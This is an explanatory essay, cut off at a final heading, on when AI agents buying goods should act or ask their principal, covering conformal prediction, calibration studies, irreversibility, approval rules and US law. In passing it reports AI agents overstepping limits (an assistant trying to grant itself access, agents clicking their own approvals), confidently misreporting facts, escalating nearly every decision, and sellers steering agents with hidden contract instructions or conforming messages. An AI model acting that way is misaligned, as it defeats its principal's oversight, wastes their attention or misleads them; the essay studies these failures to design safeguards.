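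Suppose an agent reports 97% confidence in every chair order but gets only about 80% of them right. If its confidence were corrected to match its accuracy, it would start to consult its principal about orders that carry a restocking fee. But it would have to ask about all of those orders, because the correction doesn't show which ones are wrong.

### Sets of options instead of one number

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), uses past cases to build a set of options that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses. It does not need a trustworthy probability.

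Suppose the agent has nine old orders for which it knows what the office manager wanted. For each order, it looks up the score that the model gave to the right option:

0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10

Subtracting each score from 1 gives a measure of how badly the model missed. The method sorts these misses from smallest to largest and sets q to the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where N is the number of past cases, ε is the tolerated failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new order, the agent keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. It acts if one option remains and asks her to choose if several do.

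Suppose the model now gives A a score of 0.80 and B 0.20. For a success rate of 80%, the agent uses the eighth of its nine misses, 0.70, which sets the cutoff at 0.30. Only A scores above that, so the agent orders it. For 90%, it uses the ninth miss, 0.90, which lowers the cutoff to 0.10. Both A and B score above that, so the agent asks. For 95%, it would need a tenth miss, which it doesn't have, so it must keep every option and ask each time.

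The scores don't have to be accurate for this to work. If the model often gave low scores to the right option in the past, the cutoff falls and the sets grow, so the agent asks more often but still reaches the chosen rate.

Ren and colleagues, at Princeton and Google DeepMind, applied the method to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo. In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The model proposes up to four next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here" and sets its cutoff using 400 labelled past scenarios.

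Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food with only partial information about the preferences it had to follow. They set a target success rate of 75%. KnowNo succeeded in 74% of trials and asked for help at 58% of the steps. A method that used the model's raw scores, tuned to produce equally good plans, asked at 72% of the steps. A robot that never asked succeeded in 38% of trials. However, KnowNo still needed help at least once in 92% of trials. It also reached its target with a weaker model, but had to ask for help more often. On a set of kitchen tasks with a target of 85% correct plans, it asked in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5, which is biased toward options D and E, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

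The guarantee also covers only the average. If the agent gets 90% of all orders right, the failures could include every order that the shop won't take back, because the method doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. A designer can set a stricter target for final sales, but then the agent needs past final sales to learn from. To guarantee 99.75%, the threshold for the final sale earlier, it would need at least 399 of them, which is more than any office would accumulate by buying chairs.

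New cases must also resemble the old ones, and most later work addresses this requirement. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) offers three algorithms for when the mix of cases changes, such as when an office starts to order more lamps than chairs. In detecting a language model's false statements, ordinary conformal prediction stayed near its target on average, but its individual runs missed the target by more than those of the new algorithm used for this task. *INSIGHT* (2025) instead trains a separate model to predict when a robot needs help. It compares this model with conformal prediction on familiar scenes and on scenes with moved or unfamiliar objects, where the conformal guarantee no longer formally holds.

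*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes how the guarantee from calibrating a model on answers it gives alone fails when the model reads other agents' answers, because it tends to go along with them. This happens even though the question hasn't changed, and anyone who controls the other agents' messages can cause it on purpose. For example, a seller's agent might do so just by insisting that most offices prefer B.

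### Doubt about the request and doubt about the work

An agent can be unsure what the principal wants or whether it can deliver it. Asking her can resolve the first kind of uncertainty, but it won't make the agent any better at getting through a seller's broken checkout page. In KnowNo's kitchen tests, the robot had a correct plan 87% of the time with help but completed only 76% of the tasks. Asking more questions about which bowl to use would not have closed that gap.

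A single confidence score mixes doubt about the request with doubt about the next action. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* therefore has the model give two scores at every step, one for how much the request leaves open and one for how likely the next action is to help. The agent must ask for clarification when the first score reaches 0.5.

The experiment removed details from half of the tasks in two settings, the simulated shop WebShop and a simulated household. A request for a black leather item lost its colour and material, and a household task might become "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about such a task received the full instruction. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, did 100 tasks in each setting with each of three prompts. One prompt asked for a single confidence score, another also kept the earlier scores in view, and the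 new one asked for both kinds.

F1 measures the results on a scale from 0 to 1, combining the share of the agent's questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete tasks it asked about. Averaged over the five models, F1 in the household was 0.39 with the single score, 0.50 with earlier scores in view and 0.68 with the two separate scores. In the shop it was 0.18, 0.21 and 0.46, respectively.

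This improvement looks smaller when compared with asking every time, which would score 0.67 because half the tasks were incomplete. That is about the same as the new method's score on household tasks and much higher than its score on shopping tasks. But F1 penalizes needless questions only lightly. Measured by the share of right decisions, asking every time gets 50%, while the new method gets 68% on household tasks and 49% on shopping tasks. GPT-5.1 asked about only one in ten of the incomplete shopping requests. Separating the two doubts helped, but the models were still bad at noticing what a shopping request had left out.

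The extra scoring also took attention away from the task. Across five benchmarks, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two. DeepSeek's success rate on the household tasks with missing details dropped from 54% to 23%. In the runs that failed only under the new prompt, the models often wrote at length about whether the request was complete and then only briefly about the action.

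When an agent doubts its own ability, it can still hand the work to someone better at it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out when a junior agent should pass a task to a senior one. If the senior is right with probability q, handing over costs γ, an error costs L, and the junior has T − t steps left at a cost of κ each, the junior should hand over when its belief that it will succeed is below

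q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

The first two terms are the threshold for a principal who makes mistakes, which was 91.7% with the restocking fee and an office manager who is right 95% of the time. The last term is the work the junior saves by stopping. If the junior has 15 euros of work left, the threshold rises to 96.7%, then falls back toward 91.7% as the job nears its end. An agent that doubts its ability should therefore hand over early.

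### What eight models did with the same information

An agent with a good probability still has to act on it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models from four families, a smaller and a larger one from each, on records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. (A fifth set, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a side check. The six models that took it passed on most of those decisions.)

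Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a prediction. In the second, it saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The hint included an accuracy figure, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could see how often a model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results and took the point where the model escalated half the time as its implicit threshold.

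The right-hand column below turns each threshold into the cost ratio that would justify it, using the rule 1 − c/w.

| Model | Implicit threshold | A mistake would have to cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times a question |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
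| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no ratio is high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no ratio is high enough |

A threshold over 100% means that the line never fell to one half, so by this estimate the model would escalate most decisions even if it were always right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, since nobody had told the models how to weigh mistakes against escalations. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would greatly change how often its agent asks, without changing any instructions. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious, so size didn't predict which model would be more cautious.

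DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint. If a model now escalated as often as it had when the hint gave its accuracy as 90%, they took 90% as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. This inference is indirect and is shaky for models whose escalation didn't fall steadily as the hinted accuracy rose. Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

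Two models were then told that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of escalating, which means they should escalate when less than 75% confident in their answer. Without this information, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating in 62.0% of cases. Telling it the penalties raised this to 63.9%, letting it reason at length before answering left it at 61.9%, and doing both raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini started at 64.7% and reached 75.8% with the penalties, 73.2% with more reasoning and 87.1% with both. It seems that a model needs to know the penalties and have room to work out what follows from them.

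Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, did better still. The examples for Qwen3.5-9B showed each step of the calculation: read the accuracy from the hint, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. After training, the model chose correctly in practically 100% of cases, including on film ratings, which it hadn't trained on.

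Without the hint, the model made the right decision about 84% of the time. Training had taught it to use a probability but not where to get one, so it did the arithmetic correctly with a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% score overstates its ability, because when a mistake is 50 times as bad as asking a question, almost any made-up figure leads to the right decision. At a ratio of four, where the figure matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

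Most of these models were small or already old when the paper appeared, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of 2026. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, exam questions they could answer or skip. A right answer earned one point, a skipped question earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

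GPT-5-mini responded to costs in the experiment that included the hint, but hardly at all in the exam. This is probably because the hint gave it an accuracy figure to multiply, while in the exam it had to rely on its own confidence.

Wang and colleagues then had a program skip any question for which the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. On the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. But they all still scored below zero, so each would have done better by skipping the whole exam. The program ensured that the rule was applied, but the stated confidence it relied on was still too high.

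### The agent that is wrong and sure

A confidence threshold can't catch a mistake that the agent is sure about. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5%, but the grader marked 17% of them wrong. In the restocking fee example, an agent like this would never ask, because it would estimate its expected loss at 4.50 euros per order when the actual figure was about 51. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Its answers with at least 90% confidence averaged 94.5% confidence, and 94.8% of them were right.

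When Sánchez also mixed the relevant files with many irrelevant ones, the six models together gave 72% of their wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80% or more. He later found that his grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, and under provisional revised scoring the share falls to about half. Even on that scoring, a trigger that paused the delegate only when its confidence was below 80% would miss about half of the wrong answers.

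Some designers add a reviewer that looks for faults. When Kaddour and colleagues told the second copy of the model to find bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct, the share of failed work that it gave at least a 70% chance of being correct fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, an ordinary review gave a one-line fix an 85% chance. The bug-finding review found that another part of the program would drop the new information before anyone saw it, and gave the fix 25%. The fix had failed. Bug-finding reviews cost 52 cents each, compared with 23 cents for ordinary ones. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction to find bugs lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, which the designer could have done for free by using past results to correct the estimates.

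Models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model may not catch what the first one missed. Before any work began, the three models in that study predicted whether each task would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Sánchez also found that his six models tended to fail on the same questions, though how strongly depends on the scoring. An agent that proceeds whenever models agree will therefore sometimes act on a shared error.

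Sánchez proposes demanding evidence instead of confidence. Each claim would come with what he calls a receipt, a pointer to the exact supporting passage, which someone else can open and check. The chair agent would attach the line from last year's invoice that names model A and the clause in the shop's terms about returns. He had a personal reason to want this because, while Fable 5 was helping him with the paper, it gave him accurate tables from his results and three false claims about the study's design, all in the same tone. He noticed that its account of the design was inconsistent, challenged it, and then checked the documents.

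He hasn't tested whether receipts reduce errors, and they only help if a person or a program checks them. They also can't show what the agent never looked for, such as an email in which the office manager mentions that everyone hates last year's chairs. For such mistakes, designers rely instead on rules that require the principal's approval before certain actions, however sure the agent is.

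## Commitments that need confirmation however sure the agent is

If the sale of the 40 chairs is final, the escalation threshold is 99.75%, so the agent should order without asking only if it is wrong less than once in 400 such orders. To be 95% confident that the agent is that reliable, the office manager would need to see about 1,200 final-sale orders in a row without a mistake. The manager can't rely on the agent's stated confidence instead, because an agent can be wrong while claiming to be nearly certain.

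She can avoid the problem with a fixed trigger, a rule that makes the agent ask whenever an action has a certain feature, however confident the agent is. "Ask before every final sale" costs her 10 euros per order, and she or a program can check the shop's terms to see whether it applies. The escalation threshold still applies to everything else. If returns are free, no trigger applies, but an agent that is only 60% sure of model A should still ask.

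A simpler idea is to have the agent question itself just before it commits. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, tested this by restoring agents to their exact state at a final review page and asking them to answer SUBMIT or STOP. This lowered the rate of harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points and reduced the completion of harmless tasks by less than 3. The question helped most when the warning sign was on the review page, where harmful submissions fell by 17 to 27 points. When the agent had read the warning sign several steps earlier, in the email with the request, it mostly answered SUBMIT and the question made almost no difference. So a self-check might catch the words "final sale" next to the order button, but it would probably miss the line in the office manager's first message about wanting chairs she can send back.

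### What it takes to undo an action

Which actions deserve a fixed trigger depends mainly on what it would take to undo them.

| Undoing it is | Example | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Free | An order the shop will cancel at no charge | A few minutes |
| Costly | A return with a restocking fee | A known amount, here 300 euros |
| Up to someone else | A final sale that the seller might reverse as a favour | Anything from nothing to 4,000 euros |
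| Impossible | Sending the seller a list of staff and their health needs | The whole loss |

Heyneman's deal in Davos belongs in the third row. He could ask the organisers to waive the 24,000 francs, but they decided how much he would have to pay.

The same action can move down the table within hours, for example when a shop allows free cancellation only until it ships the goods. The agent therefore has to read the shop's current terms, because the grade of an order depends on them.

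The agent also has to know which step creates the commitment. A contract generally forms when one side accepts the other's offer. If the seller quotes 190 euros a chair and the agent replies "agreed", the office manager has probably bought 40 chairs for 7,600 euros, although nobody has signed or paid anything. If the agent makes the offer itself, the seller can complete the contract by saying yes, so the last safe time to consult her is before the agent sends the offer. Common-law countries usually let her withdraw an offer until the seller accepts it, but under German law an offer binds the person who makes it for a reasonable time, unless the offer rules this out. In all of these cases, an agent that waits until the payment page to consult her would do so too late.

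An agent may consent to terms online without writing "agreed". The Legal Context Protocol, a 2026 open standard for publishing a seller's terms where agents can find them, treats an agent as having consented if it reads the terms and continues the transaction.

Once other people know of a commitment, they start to rely on it. Suppose the seller allows free cancellation for a week, and on the second day it turns away another buyer and books a van. Cancelling is still free under the seller's terms, but the seller may ask for payment for the van or refuse a discount next time. Some courts will enforce a promise that someone else reasonably relied on, even without a finished contract. The office manager relies on the order too. If she has given away the old chairs, cancelling the new ones leaves 40 people without chairs.

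### Keeping the choice open

Suppose the seller will hold 40 model A chairs at the quoted price for two days, for a fee of 20 euros. If the sale is final, ordering now at 80% confidence loses 800 euros on average. Paying for the hold and asking the office manager costs 30 euros and, if she always answers correctly, gets the right chairs. The hold would be worth buying at any price below 790 euros. With free returns, the hold would cost more than it saved.

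Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much its preservation is worth. Because building can't be undone, only someone who waits can use what they learn later. Arrow and Fisher showed that even someone who doesn't mind risk should therefore be more reluctant to build than a comparison of average benefits suggests. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, Claude Henry similarly showed that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

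Waiting can be valuable even when asking a question isn't, because information can also arrive by itself. If the office manager won't learn until Friday whether her team is moving to a building with high desks, asking her today is pointless, but a hold until Friday is still worth up to 800 euros. Waiting can also be irreversible, because the seller may run out of chairs or the end of the month may pass.

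The usual ways to postpone a commitment differ most in what happens if the principal never replies:

| Method | Has the seller committed? | If she never replies |
|---|---|---|
| Draft order | No | Nothing happens |
| Paid hold | Yes, until the hold expires | She loses 20 euros |
| Acceptance subject to her approval | Usually not | There is no order |
| Order with a cancellation period | Yes | She owns the chairs |

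A cancellation period protects the principal only if she is paying attention, and she can't count on having one. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but she is buying chairs for a business, so she depends on the shop's terms. If the agent accepts subject to her approval, she risks losing the chairs instead, because the law often treats a reply with a new condition as a new offer, which leaves the seller free to sell them to someone else.

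Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* lists two further tools, escrow (where a third party temporarily holds the money) and payments that go through only if certain conditions are met. These make it easier to get money back, but the principal may still owe it.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents at the time typically ran a task from start to finish and left the user to inspect the result. That works well when the result is a draft, but after a final sale, the office manager could not return the chairs if she found a problem with them.

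### Common triggers and what slips past them

Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* suggests that an agent stop and consult a person when a commitment exceeds a set amount, the seller is new, the terms name an unfamiliar jurisdiction or arbitration body, or the agent finds anything else anomalous. A legal alert republished on Mondaq similarly recommends a pause for unusual merchants, atypical amounts and new payment methods.

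A limit on the amount is the easiest of these to write down. One of the Legal Context Protocol's sample policies requires human approval above 10,000 dollars. With the same limit in euros, the agent could order 40 nonreturnable chairs without asking anyone. The limit is based on the price rather than on how much a mistake would cost. For example, a refundable order for 8,000 euros puts less at risk than a final sale for 900.

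An agent can also unintentionally get around a spending limit by splitting a purchase into smaller orders. Ten orders of 900 euros come to 9,000, yet none of them reaches a limit of 1,000. A limit on the running total fixes this, but it takes effect late. If that limit is 5,000 euros, the agent stops at the sixth order, after spending 4,500. The total also has to include spending by every agent working for the same principal, and every promise to pay later. A five-year subscription at 90 euros a month costs 5,400 euros, but a program that checks only today's charge counts 90. *Buyer Policy* therefore includes separate caps for the length of a contract and for recurring payments.

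The rule about new sellers requires the agent to stop at every first purchase, even a harmless one, but doesn't cover later purchases from the same seller. A swindler can deliver one cheap lamp before taking the money for 40 chairs, or take over the account of a shop the office has used for years. A familiar seller with new bank details should count as new.

Unusual terms are harder for an agent to detect. The Legal Context Protocol advises checking data fields such as the amount and the jurisdiction, and keeping the contract's natural-language text out of the decision. This prevents a dishonest seller from steering the check with instructions hidden in the contract, but the check will also miss an automatic renewal that appears only in the text. Unnoticed terms can matter a great deal. According to the protocol's legal notes, US courts generally enforce a clause about where disputes must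 be resolved if it is fair and reasonably communicated. A purchase can also pass every check and still be useless. The alert on Mondaq describes a connecting flight that meets all the traveller's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again.

Disclosing private data may cost nothing, so a spending limit won't catch it, and nobody can make the recipient forget it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the example of an agent typing personal information into an online form when the user didn't expect it to. OpenAI tested its agent on eight tasks with a high risk of this, and it passed all eight, which is encouraging, but the test was very small. An agent that asked before sharing any personal detail would stop at every delivery address, while one that asked only about obviously sensitive items could give away details that are sensitive together, such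 as an office's floor, its number of staff and the hours when it is empty. It seems better for the principal to approve kinds of data in advance, so that the agent can give any seller the address but has to ask before sharing anything about the staff.

### An approval covers one set of terms

In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky argues that an approval should apply only to the transaction the person saw, and that a material change should cancel it. He imagines an employee who approves a purchase of machinery after a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, raises the quantity and changes the delivery address. Tsipursky also wants approvals to have a time limit, such as five minutes for a narrowly defined action, so that nobody can use an approval given in the morning for a payment that afternoon.

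The Legal Context Protocol lets an agent check that a seller's terms have not changed. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the terms, which is a string of characters that a standard formula computes from the document. Changing even a comma produces a different string. Before the agent commits, it downloads the terms, computes their fingerprint and compares it with the published one. Level 3 of the protocol adds a digital signature, which records who agreed to which document and when.

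If the terms had to match the office manager's approval exactly, the agent would have to ask her again even if delivery became 50 cents cheaper. She could instead approve a range: 40 of model A, at most 7,600 euros including delivery, by the 28th, with returns for at least 14 days. The agent can then accept anything within the range, and must ask again if any term falls outside it.

Approvals should also work only once. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes a request for access to a company dashboard. The user's confirmation covers one action on one dashboard and expires if unused. If the connection fails after the system saves the request and the agent resends it, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. Without this safeguard, an agent that resubmits an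 order for 40 chairs because a website is slow could end up buying 80.

Vuppala's other condition is that a person must give the approval. An agent that controls the browser may be able to click the approve button itself, so for risky actions he recommends a form of approval the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a physical security key.

### What products and draft standards require

OpenAI has used fixed triggers since its first agent for operating a web browser. Its *Operator System Card* (January 2025) lists confirmation prompts before critical actions as one safeguard against mistakes that are hard to reverse. *Morae* (2025), a study of agents that pause for the user's choices, reproduces a prompt with a typical version of the rule. In it, the agent asks before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase or a deletion, but not before adding items to a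 cart.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, to ask before taking actions that affect the outside world. In tests, it asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Among critical actions, it asked before 100.0% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. The agent also stopped working on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, when the user looked away from the conversation for too long. OpenAI prohibited some actions even with the user's approval, including transfers between financial accounts and similar tasks, which the model refused in 89% of tests.

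The newer GPT-5.6 models follow a confirmation policy in their instructions. OpenAI can change this policy without training a new model, and developers can partly adapt it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the three models scored 98% to 100% on confirming financial transactions, 98% to 99% on high-stakes messages, and 93% to 94% on other actions. If real purchases resembled the test and the misses were independent, a user whose agent scored 98% would have a 64% chance of at least one unconfirmed purchase in 50. The card also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding another irreversible mistake, overwriting the user's data (0.83 compared with 0.88), after OpenAI stopped relying on extra-cautious prompts.

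OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions. These results all come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The confirmation rates also penalise an agent only for failing to ask, so one that asked before every click would score 100%.

A learned trigger is also not quite fixed, since the model may fail to follow it. In Vuppala's test, an assistant that was supposed to file an access request tried to grant the access itself after hearing that the dashboard's owner was away. His solution is to have the application refuse the call, whatever the agent's reasons.

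The Legal Context Protocol does not require agents to get human approval, although the payments news site PYMNTS reported that it halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, published by the American Arbitration Association, one of the two organisations in charge of the standard, describes it as an audit trail that neither slows nor blocks a deal. Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only one field, a link to the seller's terms. The rules about human approval are advice, so a company can comply fully even if its agents never consult a person.

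Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes enforcement by a separate control program that the agent can't switch off. The paper is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It is a work in progress, not a standard, and expires on 30 December 2026.

Under Sato's proposal, several triggers, such as an exhausted budget, must not depend on the agent's confidence, although the draft somewhat inconsistently gives one of them, for suspected legal violations, its own confidence threshold. When the control program detects a problem and the agent has reported no doubt, it logs the discrepancy, which would give designers a record of where their agent is confident but wrong. The program also requests confirmation before irreversible actions, but only if someone has marked that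 type of action as irreversible and switched the requirement on. That would work for deleting a database, but less well for ordering chairs, which can be reversed at some shops and not others.

### What US law lets a principal undo

If an agent buys the wrong thing with its principal's money, US payment law mostly doesn't treat the payment as unauthorised. As the alert on Mondaq explains, a consumer who gives an agent their bank login has presumably authorised the transfers it makes, even ones the consumer didn't intend. Credit card users have more recourse, because they can dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. In practice, the merchant then bears the loss. For business payments and wire transfers, the order generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith. Whether the company behind the agent owes its user anything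 depends on the facts, including what the user told it and what records exist.

The purchase is a separate matter from the payment. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows software agents to form contracts even if no person reviewed what they did. Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of some errors they make when dealing with another party's software, such as typing 400 chairs instead of 40. This applies only if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

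Section 10 probably won't help the office manager, because it protects individuals and she is buying for an organisation. It also covers an individual's own mistakes, and her agent's may not count as hers. Even a private buyer would struggle if the agent had clicked straight through the shop's review page, because that page was the chance to correct the error. Principals therefore can't count on the law to undo most of their agents' mistakes, and have to prevent them.

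### When an agent can ask less often

An agent that learns from its principal's answers should need fewer of them over time, but this is harder to achieve when mistakes are irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent tries to get through the whole series almost as safely as the mentor would, while the share of situations in which it asks falls towards zero.

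The paper makes three main assumptions. First, the mentor follows a fixed policy, which needn't be perfect. Second, the agent never observes how risky an action was, so it can learn only by asking. Third, the mentor's answers carry over between similar situations. Using the mentor's answer for situation x′ in situation x adds a risk of at most L‖x − x′‖, where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations.

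Their first, negative result is that in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides all situations into many small groups in which the right action varies independently, so an answer about one group reveals nothing about the others. Suppose L is 1 and there are a million decisions in 10,000 such groups. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 groups, and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 70,000.

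The second result is positive but also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies simple enough to learn. The agent can then follow whichever policy best fits the mentor's answers so far, except that it asks at random every so often and whenever the situation is too far from any earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking then fall to zero. Neither exception depends on how confident the agent is. The second closely resembles the trigger for new sellers, but it measures how new the whole situation is.

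The proven bound on the rate of asking falls extremely slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of decisions. Halving it takes 64 times as many decisions when n is 1, and about four trillion times as many when n is 10. An agent might ask less often in practice, since the proof gives only an upper limit.

In this model, a decision doesn't affect the agent's later options unless a catastrophe happens. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and still gives an algorithm whose rate of asking for help falls towards zero.

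Consulting an office manager is less straightforward than consulting a mentor. Two orders can look almost identical to the agent although one is refundable and the other is final, so the designer has to give return terms a lot of weight in how the agent measures the difference between orders. The manager's preferences can also change. If she stops liking model A, the next order will look just like the last ten, and the agent will find out only if it happens to ask her at random.

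## When to ask, and what to do until the answer comes

So far, a question to the office manager has cost 10 euros no matter when it reached her. A question that arrives just after she has sent an email probably costs less, and one that arrives while she is working out next year's budget costs more. The answer is also worth less if it comes after the agent has done half the work on a wrong assumption, and sometimes no answer comes.

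### What an interruption costs

Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), price an interruption at the amount a person would pay to avoid it. A program can't see directly how busy someone is, so it has to average over the possibilities:

ECI(D) = Σⱼ p(Aⱼ | E) · u(D, Aⱼ).

ECI is the expected cost of interruption. D is the kind of interruption, such as a phone call or a silent pop-up, Aⱼ is a state the person might be in, and E is the evidence about that state. u(D, Aⱼ) is what she would pay to avoid D in that state.

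Suppose the question about the chairs costs the office manager 4 euros when she is free and 16 when she is concentrating, because she has to get back into her work afterward. If the agent treats the two as equally likely, the expected cost is 10 euros. If she has been typing in one document for half an hour and is 90% likely to be concentrating, it is 14.80 euros. If she has just closed the file and is 90% likely to be free, it is 5.20. With free returns, ordering model A without asking loses 6 euros on average, so the agent should ask her after she closes the file but not while she is typing.

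To find out whether software could estimate these probabilities, Horvitz and Apacible filmed two people in their offices for five hours each. The two then watched the recordings and rated how disruptive an interruption would have been at each point, as low, medium or high. A program learned to predict the ratings from computer activity, the calendar, the sound in the room and a camera that tracked where the person was looking. It was right 73% of the time for one person and 64% for the other, while always guessing the most common rating would have been right 53% and 37% of the time. With computer activity alone, the program was right 64% and 60% of the time. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the test cases were two-second slices picked at random from the same recordings, and most of them came right next to nearly identical slices in the training data.

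A model trained on one of the two users was right only 28% or 32% of the time about the other, which is worse than guessing, so each user has to supply some data of their own. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible's *BusyBody* collected this data by occasionally interrupting users to ask how interruptible they were.

The amount people would pay to avoid an interruption may not reflect how it affects them. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, most of them German university students, played a human resources manager with a full inbox. In two of three rounds, someone acting as their supervisor phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes. Excluding the time spent on interruptions, participants finished the interrupted rounds faster, in about 20 minutes instead of 23. They made no more errors, though they wrote slightly shorter emails. But on a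 20-point scale, they rated their stress at about 9.3 instead of 6.9 and their frustration at 6.6 instead of 4.7. They also reported more effort and time pressure.

Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose to interruptions. A company that judged its agents only by how much work their users got done could therefore conclude that the agents' questions did no harm. People also took about as long whether the supervisor asked about staff or about hot dogs for the company party, so keeping a question on the topic the principal is working on may not make it less disruptive. Each round lasted only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people get used to interruptions over months or wear out.

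### Waiting for a free moment

An agent can hold a question until its principal is free, but only for a limited time. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, study policies that deliver a message when the person becomes free or when a time limit runs out, whichever comes first. They logged 4,803 busy spells among 113 users of a telephone system at Microsoft. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within a minute or two, so a short wait would usually have avoided the interruption.

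Each user here had defined "busy" for the system by the program in use and whether there was a conversation in the room, so someone who briefly switched programs could count as free while still deep in thought. Spells also vary a lot in length between people. In the office recordings from 2003, one participant's busiest spells averaged 21 seconds and the other's averaged 202.

To find the best time limit, let c be the extra cost of interrupting someone who is busy, f(t) the cost of delivering the message after a delay t, and λ the rate at which a busy person becomes free. Waiting a moment longer adds f′(t) to the cost of delay and saves λc on average, so the agent should keep waiting while

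f′(t) < λc.

If breaking the office manager's concentration costs 12 euros and her busy spells last 43 seconds on average, λc is about 17 euros a minute. Delaying an order of chairs costs less than that, so the agent should wait until she is free, unless there is a deadline. If the seller's offer ends at five o'clock, the cost of delay jumps then, and the agent should usually interrupt her shortly before, even if she is in a meeting.

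### How fast an answer loses its value

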